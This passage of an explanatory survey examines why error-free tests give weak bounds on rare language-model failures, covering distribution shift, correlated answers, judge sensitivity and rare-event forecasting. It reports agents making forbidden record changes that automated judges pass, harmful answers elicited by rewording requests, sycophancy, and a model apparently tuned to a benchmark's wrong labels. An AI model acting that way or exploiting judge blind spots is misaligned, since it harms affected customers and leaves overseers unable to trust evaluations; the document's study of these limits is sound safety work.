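The formula for $T$ uses assumes that each use starts from scratch. This may not hold for an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four milestones. Testers place the agent at the start of each milestone ten times, and it fails all 40 attempts. The paper examines how many attempts at single milestones the agent can make in use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%.

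At 97.5% confidence, the answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the answer is only 10. When each milestone has the same small success probability $q$, the chance of completing the task in $B$ attempts is roughly $Bq^4$ if failures erase progress and $(Bq)^4/24$ if they don't, so it grows much faster with $B$ when progress is permanent. Both answers require that no milestone is ever easier in use than in the test, whatever the agent has done before, and the test does not check this.

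### Test inputs unlike those in use

The upper bound applies to the distribution the testers sampled from. If a bot gets every question that mentions a gift card wrong and all others right, and the share of gift card questions rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50 after Christmas, its error rate rises from 0.02% to 2% without any change to the bot, and testers who saw no errors in November would have no warning of the increase.

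Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point about conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They observe that an operating system's reliability varies greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another.

If testers know how far the two distributions differ, they can convert the test's upper bound into one for the error rate in use. If no kind of question is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most ten times the error rate in the test, so testers can multiply the upper bound by ten. But if the test leaves out a kind of question entirely, no factor is large enough. Kaur states the general result that, without an assumption linking the two distributions, a clean test places no limit on the error rate in use.

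Kaur measured the difference in practice by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real requests from chatbot users. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real requests. The comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks may be more similar to real attackers' requests, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of those to check against.

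### Many answers from few prompts

Suppose the staff ask each of 300 questions ten times. All 3,000 answers are correct, and the shop reports an upper bound of 0.1%. If 1% of customers' questions contain a phrase that the bot always misreads, a random sample of 300 questions has a 4.9% chance of including none of them, however many times each question is repeated. With 3,000 separately drawn questions, that chance would be less than one in a trillion. The repeated answers add nothing in this case, so the valid upper bound is 1%, the bound for 300 questions.

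If errors on the same question were completely independent, all 3,000 answers would count. For the cases in between, statisticians divide the number of answers by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 1.9, which leaves about 1,580 effective answers and a bound of 0.19%.

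Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each question has its own error probability. For this example, that model gives a bound of about 0.14%.

Both calculations need a value for $\rho$, which cannot be estimated from a test with no errors. If every answer is correct, the answers don't vary, so the data don't show whether errors would occur together. The staff could take $\rho$ from an earlier test with errors. Otherwise, the safe choice is to count questions instead of answers. If the questions are variations on 40 templates, counting only the 40 templates is safer still.

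In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the effect of clustering on Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Correcting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error of the average score, so the 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction was only 10%, so the number of questions per passage does not alone determine the size of the correction. These figures concern average scores, and rare errors could cluster more or less strongly. Like the uncorrected formula, Miller's correction gives a standard error of zero when every score is the same, so it cannot measure the uncertainty that remains after a test with no observed errors.

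Developers do not always report enough to tell which unit they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The card does not give the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the error rate per response. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were bad, which suggests that bad responses cluster strongly by prompt.

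Tests by human attackers have a similar problem. Kaur considers a hundred messages from one expert to be a single trial if the expert adapts each message to the last reply, because the attempts depend on each other. A second, independent trial would start over with another expert or with no memory of the first trial.

Repeating a question can bound the error probability for that question alone. If the bot answers it correctly 3,000 times, the upper bound on that probability, $R(x)$, is 0.1%. Nazeri and colleagues calculate bounds of this type for harmful responses to a single prompt. In their example, a model produced no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, so the bound applies only to the temperature that the testers used.

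### Stopping, restarting and choosing the best

Ending a test as soon as the result looks good, which researchers often warn against, is harmless when the test has found no errors and the count begins with the first answer. If the staff plan to ask a bot 3,000 questions but stop after 300 clean answers, they must report the weaker bound for 300. The reported bound can be below the true error rate only if the bot passes a run of questions that it had less than a 5% chance of passing, and checking the results along the way does not raise that chance.

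A clean run is weaker evidence if the testers ignored earlier errors. If the bot fails on question 120 and they start a new count, they may eventually get a clean run of 300 even from a poor bot. With a true error rate of 1%, each fresh set of 300 questions has a 4.9% chance of being clean, and the chance of at least one clean set in ten is about 40%.

A less obvious mistake is to extend the test after an error and use the ordinary formula for the longer test. To show an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the staff need either 299 questions with no errors or 473 with at most one. A bot with an error rate of 1% would pass either test alone no more than 5% of the time. But if the staff start with the first test and switch to the second when an error appears, the bot would pass about 7.6% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that testers who choose the rule after seeing results,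 or who also accept some results that contain errors, must calculate the risk for the whole procedure.

Selecting among several systems has the same effect as restarting. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of the bot on 300 questions each, and every version has an error rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one version makes no errors in its test is about 63%. If the developer mentions only that version in a press release, the reported upper bound would be 0.99%, slightly below the version's actual error rate.

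The developer can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% risk by 20, which raises the bound for the chosen version to about 2%. A simpler solution is to test that version again on new questions and report only the second test. Readers can't apply either correction unless they know how many versions the developer tried.

### Changes after the test

Suppose the bot gets 1 of 500 questions wrong, so the staff add an instruction, run the same 500 questions again and find no errors. They have adjusted the bot to these questions, so the second run is not a random sample of how it will answer others. For a valid bound, they need new questions and must restart the count of questions tested at zero.

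Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers cannot simply carry over the earlier evidence, even when the change is small, because a repair may introduce a new fault and the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. To be confident from testing alone that the software is at least as reliable as before, engineers would have to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. This is at least as hard for a language model, since a change in its training or instructions can affect its answer to any question.

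Repeated testing and repair also bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time increased almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to show up first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

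### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft software engineers met the limits of testing long before chatbots existed. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating over 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such a requirement. The two NASA researchers considered failure probabilities of $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ for flights of one to ten hours. At $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight, the average time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours. The expected time until the first failure then depends on how many copies run at once:

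| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is too few for a reliable conclusion. To distinguish this system from one ten times worse, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and a 1% risk of accepting the bad one, testers would have to wait for three failures, which would take an expected 342 years with 10,000 copies. A test with no failures would take about as long, because by the rule of three it needs about $3 \times 10^{10}$ hours of failure-free running in total.

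Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could avoid this by combining several programs, each written by a different team. If two programs each failed on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures were independent, both would fail together on only 1 in a million. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written programs processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens partly because some inputs are harder than others for every program. A vendor who has two language models check each other therefore cannot multiply their error rates without evidence that they fail on different questions. To show directly that joint failures are rare enough, the vendor would need to test the pair as much as a single system with the same target.

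Testing can still establish a very low error rate for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process test inputs quickly, an exception that Butler and Finelli identify. If a system receives one input a month but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 16 days. A chatbot may be more like these systems than like a flight controller, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A large company could run a test of three million answers.

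Someone or something must still decide whether each answer is correct, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini found that cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the judge had become more important as a result. If the judge misses errors, a bad system can show no observed errors however many answers are tested.

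### What failure-free operation predicts

An upper bound limits the error rate, but a customer may prefer a forecast of how long the system will continue without an error. Littlewood and Strigini derive such a forecast with Bayesian statistics, which begins with a prior belief and updates it with evidence. They assume that failures occur at random with a constant rate and that the observer initially considers every possible rate equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

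$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure thus has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one. Its chance of running for another 10,000 hours is about 9%. To have a 50% chance of running for another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without a failure.

The equivalent formula for separate answers, with the same kind of prior, gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+T+1)$ that the next $T$ answers are all correct after $n$ correct answers. After 500 correct answers, the shop has about a 50% chance of another 500 and about a 0.05% chance of a year without a mistake, at a million questions a year.

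This forecast depends on the prior, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that complete ignorance is unrealistic. Engineers usually know something about how a system was built and how similar systems have performed. The prior also gives no weight to an error rate of exactly zero, which a mathematical proof might make plausible. An observer with good grounds for optimism would therefore make a better forecast than the formula gives.

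To find out how much the prior matters, they ask what prior belief would lead an observer to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must have given it a 45.8% chance before the test, which the 1,000 hours raise to 50%. In another, the prior is 49.9%, so the test adds almost nothing. Nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior, so the case for the system depends on whether other evidence justifies that prior.

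Later authors often cited this work as setting a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, below which nobody could make a credible claim. Littlewood and Strigini reply that they never proposed one. They think the limit varies between systems, depending on how much testing people can do, how much confidence they require and what else they know about the system.

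## Forecasting errors too rare to appear in a test

A count of errors treats all correct answers alike, although the system may have been much more likely to make an error on some inputs than on others. Suppose the refund bot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misstating the rule on one question and a one-in-a-billion chance on another. If an evaluator asks each question once, the bot will almost certainly answer both correctly. An evaluator who could measure those chances would know much more about future errors.

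Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the elicitation probability. It is the probability that a randomly sampled answer to a fixed input shows a given behaviour. When that behaviour is an error, the elicitation probability equals $R(x)$.

Small elicitation probabilities appear to be common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, sampling its words randomly, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes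 may explain part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests the judge wrongly flags harmless answers less often than that, at least when the answers are Olmo's.

### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use the elicitation probabilities of a few inputs to forecast the highest one among many more. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, restate the method, which has five steps:

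1. Draw $m$ inputs from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and measure the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$, using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.001 gives a score of −1.93, and 0.5 gives 0.37. Scores have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line through them never leads to a probability above 1.
3. Sort the scores. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of all possible inputs that score above $\psi$. At the $i$-th highest score, estimate this share as $i/(m+1)$.
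4. Fit the line $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$ to the ten highest scores. The slope $a$ is negative, because higher scores are rarer, and $b$ is the intercept.
5. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one input in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S = 1/n$ and solving for the score gives

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad \text{which corresponds to the probability} \qquad e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}.$$

The original paper prints $-b$ in place of $+b$, a slip that contradicts the line before it.

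The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. For many distributions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of curves. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, in which the share of draws above $x$ is $1 - e^{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}}$, where $\mu$ and $\beta$ set the position and width of the curve. For large $x$ this is close to $e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$, whose logarithm, $-x/\beta + \mu/\beta$, is a straight line.

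Suppose the shop's staff measure 1,000 questions. The worst has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, and the tenth worst has 1 in 100,000. A line through these two points (the real method would use all ten) has $a \approx -4.5$ and $b \approx -15.6$, and gives this forecast:

| Number of questions | Highest elicitation probability among them |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% |
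| 100,000 | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 22% |

If the bot answered each of the 1,000 questions once, it would have a more than 99% chance of making no errors. With no errors, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3%, or 3,000 errors per million questions. The line implies about nine errors per million, which is far below that bound but not zero.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 subjects. The team made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Anthropic released these models in 2024, and they are now several generations old.

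The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a system look safer than it is.

Some of the misses were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal method. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000.

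These results also use a narrow definition of the behaviour. The team calculated the probability that the model would output one particular harmful sentence, although many others would be just as harmful. This calculation takes a single pass through the model and avoids sampling. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each request and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In some cases, no request in the evaluation set had an elicitation probability above 50% but at least one in the larger set did. The method predicted this in 75% of those cases.

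Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one error when the model answers each of $n$ inputs once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

This can be close to 1 even if every $p_i$ is small. When made from 1,000 requests, this forecast was off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

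Estimating a low elicitation probability by sampling takes many answers. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and many more for a good estimate. Calculating the probability of one sentence takes less work, but it helps little with the refund bot, which could misstate the rule in thousands of ways.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model that makes the error often, sample from that version, and correct for the difference. To create it, they compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and partly remove the component associated with refusing. If $q(y)$ is the probability that the unsafe version gives answer $y$, and $p(y)$ is the probability that the original does, the estimate from $k$ samples is

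$$\hat R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge calls the answer an error and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose the unsafe version gives a certain wrong answer 1 time in 10 and the original gives it 1 time in 100,000. Each time that answer appears, it counts as one ten-thousandth of an error.

If the two versions differ too much, a few answers with huge weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the unsafe version with the original, or switch to the original after the first few words, and search for the settings that give the steadiest estimates. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

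They also tested two of the models for hallucination using 20 leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, a hoax animal. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which was rarer than hallucination in these tests.

Rewording a request without changing its meaning could greatly change its elicitation probability. For Phi-4, another of the five models, one request had a probability of about one in a million as originally worded and 19% in the worst of 25 rewordings. Ordinary sampling, with 100 answers per request, confirmed the pattern. Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and 31% of their worst rewordings. A low elicitation probability for one wording of a refund question is therefore weak evidence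 about the others.

Importance sampling can also give an estimate of zero for an error that is possible. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a new method that samples only from the original model. The new method pauses during generation, copies the partial answers that seem to be heading towards an error, and adjusts their weights to compensate. One test event had a true probability of about 1 in 80,000. With 14,336 samples, the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues estimated this probability as exactly zero in about 11% of runs, and the best version of the new method did so in about 3%. Ordinary sampling would do so in about 84%.

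Liu and colleagues then widened the definition of an error but reused the same samples. The importance-sampling estimate was up to 58% too low, because the samples were concentrated on errors under the old definition. A vendor who adds a rule after such a test would have to sample again.

Both methods require access to the model's internals, which outsiders lack for most commercial systems. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the outputs. It finds the inputs with the worst results, searches near them for worse ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long outputs. But a program generated the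 inputs from random numbers, and they warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### When the line misleads

The forecast assumes that the evaluation set contains the kinds of input that cause the worst errors in use. In the gift card example, where 1 question in 5,000 triggers the error, a set of 1,000 questions has an 82% chance of including no such question. If it does include none, the line describes only the other questions, and the forecast may be far too low. Fitting the line better would not help, because the other questions contain no information about gift cards.

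Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 real chatbot prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, the typical forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true maximum was 5 to 246 times the forecast. These forecasts used only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest set in the original study. With 5,000 prompts, the average forecast was too high on four of the five measures they tried, so an evaluator can't assume the error will always be in the same direction.

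Ten points also determine the line poorly. The method treats the worst of 1,000 questions as a one-in-a-thousand question, but there is about a 10% chance that questions at least that bad are rarer than 1 in 10,000. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this kind of noise remains even if the true tail is straight. If the tail curves, the error can grow as the line extends further. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and a service that receives billions of questions may need to forecast further than that. They also give no margin of error for their forecasts, so a forecast is not an upper confidence bound.

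Inputs also change over time. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes real use as a changing distribution over users, languages, conversation histories and other factors. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a partial remedy, testing a new model in realistic conversations before release. This makes the test inputs more representative, but Eshra and colleagues note that such direct estimates become imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough. The forecast also does not cover an attacker who adapts to the system's replies, because the attacker's inputs do not come from a fixed distribution.

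### Why a forecast can refute a claim but not confirm it

Suppose the shop advertises fewer than one error per million refund questions. A test of 1,000 questions that finds no errors can't contradict this claim, but the forecast of nine errors per million does, before anyone has seen a wrong answer. The forecast could be wrong, so it gives strong reason to doubt the claim but doesn't disprove it.

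A universal claim is easier to refute because the staff need only one question with an elicitation probability above zero, and they don't need to fit a line. If they can calculate that the model would give a particular wrong answer 1 time in 1,000, the claim is false for the model even if the model has never given that answer. The claim is also false for the whole system unless a filter or check would always stop the answer. The staff can confirm the calculation by asking the question 3,000 times, which has a 95% chance of producing at least one error.

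The method cannot confirm a universal claim, because the probability it forecasts, $e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$, is above zero however low $Q(n)$ is. An input with an elicitation probability of zero has no finite score, so it can't be one of the ten points. If the bot always gives the same answer to the same question, each probability is either 0 or 1, and a test with no errors produces no finite scores to fit.

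Sampling can also miss errors on a question that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering wrongly, since 100 samples will show no errors about 90% of the time. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) looks for rare mistakes on school mathematics problems that models almost always solve. Where a million evaluations produced no failures, it reports a failure rate between 0 and 0.00053% rather than zero.

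## How errors missed by the judge produce a false zero

The bounds and forecasts above assume that the judge recognises every error. A test records only the errors the judge flags, so a reported zero means that the judge flagged none. Suppose the shop's staff have no time to read 300 answers, so they ask a second language model to check them. If the second model makes the same mistake about gift cards as the bot, it will pass every wrong answer the bot gives about them.

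### The corrected upper bound

Two numbers describe a judge. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of real errors that it flags, and its false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. If the system's error rate is $p$, the share of outputs that the judge flags is on average

$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

The chance that $n$ independent outputs produce no flag is $(1-r)^n$. Since $r$ is at least $sp$, this chance is at most $(1-sp)^n$. A test with no flags therefore limits the product $sp$ in the same way that a test with no errors limits $p$. Dividing by $s$ gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

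$$p \;\le\; \frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{s} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{ns}.$$

| Sensitivity | Upper bound after 300 outputs with no flags | Outputs with no flags needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 0.85 | 1.17% | 351 |
| 0.4 | 2.5% | 748 |
| 0.1 | 9.9% | 2,995 |

If the judge's sensitivity is 0.85, the result barely changes. If it is 0.1, the same 300 outputs are compatible with a bot that misinforms almost one customer in ten. If it is zero, the outputs can't put a bound on the error rate, however many are checked.

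The formula ignores false alarms because they can only add flags. Staff often check each flag by hand and remove the false alarms, but nobody checks the unflagged outputs. This routine can lower the reported error count but never raise it.

### Errors that survive tuning

A judge's sensitivity is an average over different kinds of error, and tuning a system changes how common each kind is. Suppose that in every 10,000 answers the refund bot misquotes the 30-day limit 85 times and gets a gift card question wrong 15 times. The judge flags every misquoted limit but none of the gift card errors, so its sensitivity is 0.85. The staff then correct the bot until the judge flags nothing. The bot still gets 15 gift card answers in 10,000 wrong, and the judge's sensitivity is now zero because it misses all of them.

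If the staff now run 30,000 new questions, see no flags and divide by the old sensitivity, they will report an upper bound of 0.012%, but the true rate is 0.15%, about 13 times higher. New questions do not help because the problem is in the judge. The staff have to measure sensitivity again on the final version of the bot, preferably with a judge that was not used in the tuning.

Training can make errors harder to detect even if nobody tunes the model against the detector. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five small open base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. After post-training, wrong answers that the model gave a probability of at least 95% were 10 to 35 times more common. One way to detect errors is to ask the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. On base models, this method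 rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 78% of the time. On post-trained models the figure was 51%, barely above chance, because about two thirds of the confident errors came back unchanged when the models answered again.

### What judges miss

Judges have particular trouble noticing when a claim is absent from its source. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven language models the full text of recent decisions by the New York State Court of Appeals and 3,396 short claims about them. Half of the claims contradicted the decision, a quarter were supported by it, and a quarter added something it never mentions, such as an invented precedent or a plausible date. The models marked 4.3% of the contradictions as supported, but 15.4% of the additions. As judges of a legal research tool, they would have a sensitivity of about 0.96 to contradictions and 0.85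 to additions.

The rate for absent claims ranged from 3.67% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.76% for Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini may have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz also used it to extract the examples they modelled the claims on. Some labels are also debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision cited only the relevant section of traffic law. Models often accepted this claim, which the benchmark counts as a mistake.

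Other errors leave no sign in the text that the judge reads. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an office assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the files is restricted to managers and human resources staff, but neither its name nor its location reveals this. Wu and Gong ran five models on 60 cases designed to cause such violations and 60 similar but harmless ones. Human reviewers found violations in 304 of the 600 runs.

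A keyword checker that saw only the visible content caught 122 of these violations, a sensitivity of 0.4. A checker with access to the fictional company's complete records caught 267. Wu and Gong do not claim that the keyword checker matches commercial products, but even a much better checker limited to the same text would lack the facts needed to identify the violations.

The review also changed 32 of the 600 labels that the runs had inherited from the design of the cases. In 18 runs of harmless cases, the model had broken a rule in an unexpected way, and in 14 runs of risky cases, it had avoided the violation. An evaluator who relied on the original labels would have missed those 18 violations.

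In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied agents that can change a customer's records. Im simulated 2,160 conversations with an airline or a shop, running each of 90 tasks three times with every combination of two agent models and four sets of safeguards. Im scored each conversation in four ways. The benchmark's own method compared the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones. The language model GPT-4.1 mini judged the transcript twice, once with the company's written policy and once without it. Finally, a simple rule checked whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change and left it alone otherwise.

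The benchmark's method and the judge without the policy agreed on only 56.2% of conversations. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time, so random variation in its verdicts does not explain the gap. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed the database comparison.

To check the verdicts, two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the automatic scores. In 11 of them, the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that did not qualify. The judge, given shortened transcripts, passed all 11 whether or not it was also given the policy. When Im gave it the full transcripts, it caught one without the policy and none with it. Its measured sensitivity was therefore 0.1 or less, but with only 11 cases the true value could be as high as about 0.36.

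A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the two people had judged entirely correct. Even a perfect agent would almost never get a result of zero errors from such a judge. The simple rule also caught all 11, but this is weak evidence that it works well, because the definition of these cases included an unexpected change to the database. Of the 53 conversations in which the agent wrongly made, omitted or mishandled a change, the rule caught 24.

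The two annotators gave the same label in 84.2% of conversations on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, and in 75.0% on whether its decision to change the data was right. They agreed on policy compliance in 65.0% of conversations, and in 74.2% after they clarified the criterion. An evaluator who called every conversation compliant would have matched the final human labels an estimated 68.8% of the time, more often than any of the four automatic methods. A judge can therefore agree with people fairly often even if its sensitivity is zero, meaning that it detects no violations.

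### Wrong reference answers

Many judges compare outputs with a list of reference answers, which may contain mistakes. Suppose staff write the answers to 300 test questions and enter 60 days instead of 30 for one of them. The test will then mark the correct answer as an error and accept the wrong one, so the bot can get a perfect score only by answering that question incorrectly.

Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of the items in SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, are faulty. A model that matched every reference answer would probably repeat some of these mistakes, perhaps because it had seen the answers in training.

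Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the responses of 114 models to search for mislabelled items among the 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Stronger models normally match the reference answer more often than weaker ones, but this pattern tends to reverse when the reference is wrong. For each item, Land and Bikel therefore fitted one curve on which an arbitrarily strong model always matches the reference and another on which it never does. They flagged the 874 items that the second curve fitted better.

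Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. If that 3% applies to all of the roughly 18,000 unflagged items in the analysis, the method missed about 550 faulty ones. GPT-5.4 produced these figures by combining the judgments of several strong models, so they would not include a mistake that those models share with the reference answers.

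Land and Bikel trace many wrong labels to automatic rules for building test items, and others to older benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose mistakes reappear in later tests. They also found that the model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Its score hides these errors because the benchmark counts agreement with a wrong label as correct. The model may have trained on data that overlaps with the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

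The number of label errors a study finds depends on its judges. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examines the test portion of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. It reports 191 label errors according to one model, 118 that at least two of three models confirmed, and 38 that all three confirmed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates from human labels that 41% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, are wrong. The paper's model judges missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found in another set, ImageNet-A.

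### Planting known errors

The staff can measure a judge's sensitivity by planting known errors among ordinary answers and counting how many it flags. If it flags all $k$, the 95% lower confidence bound on its sensitivity is $0.05^{1/k}$, which is 0.85 for 19 planted errors and 0.95 for 59. If the judge misses some, the staff need about 200 planted errors to measure a sensitivity near 0.85 to within 5 percentage points.

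Uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity also raises the upper bound on the error rate. Suppose the judge catches 85 of 100 planted errors and then flags none of 300 answers. If the staff treat the sensitivity as exactly 0.85, the bound is 1.17%. If they instead split the permitted 5% risk equally between the two measurements, the sensitivity could be as low as 0.765, and the bound rises to 1.6%.

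The planted errors must resemble the real ones. In Demir and Canbaz's benchmark, which consists largely of planted errors, the models correctly labeled an average of 97% of claims with an altered condition but only 72% of those with an invented precedent. The mix of errors therefore has a large effect on the measured sensitivity. Copies of errors that the developer has already fixed are a poor choice, since the judge may have found the originals.

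### Auditing outputs that the judge passed

People can find errors that nobody thought to plant by reading a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed. If the judge flagged nothing, this audit is a smaller test with human judges, and the usual bound depends on how many outputs they read, regardless of how many the model judge passed. They need to read 299 outputs without finding an error for a bound of 1%, or 2,995 for a bound of 0.1%.

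Human auditors miss errors too, so this bound must be divided by their sensitivity. Careful reading is also slow. The two annotators in Fan and colleagues' study took around ten hours to extract and check about 120 claims from research answers. At that pace, 2,995 claims would take about 250 hours.

### Adding a second judge

Two judges with a sensitivity of 0.85 would together miss only about 2% of errors if their misses were independent, but judges, like separately written programs, tend to fail on the same inputs. All seven models got eight of Demir and Canbaz's 3,396 claims wrong. If their mistakes were independent, the models' overall accuracies would imply a chance of less than one in ten million that all seven would fail on a given claim. Asking the same model again helps even less than adding a different one. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*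 (2025) tested seven open models on 250 items and found strong correlation between repeated judgments of the same item in every setting.

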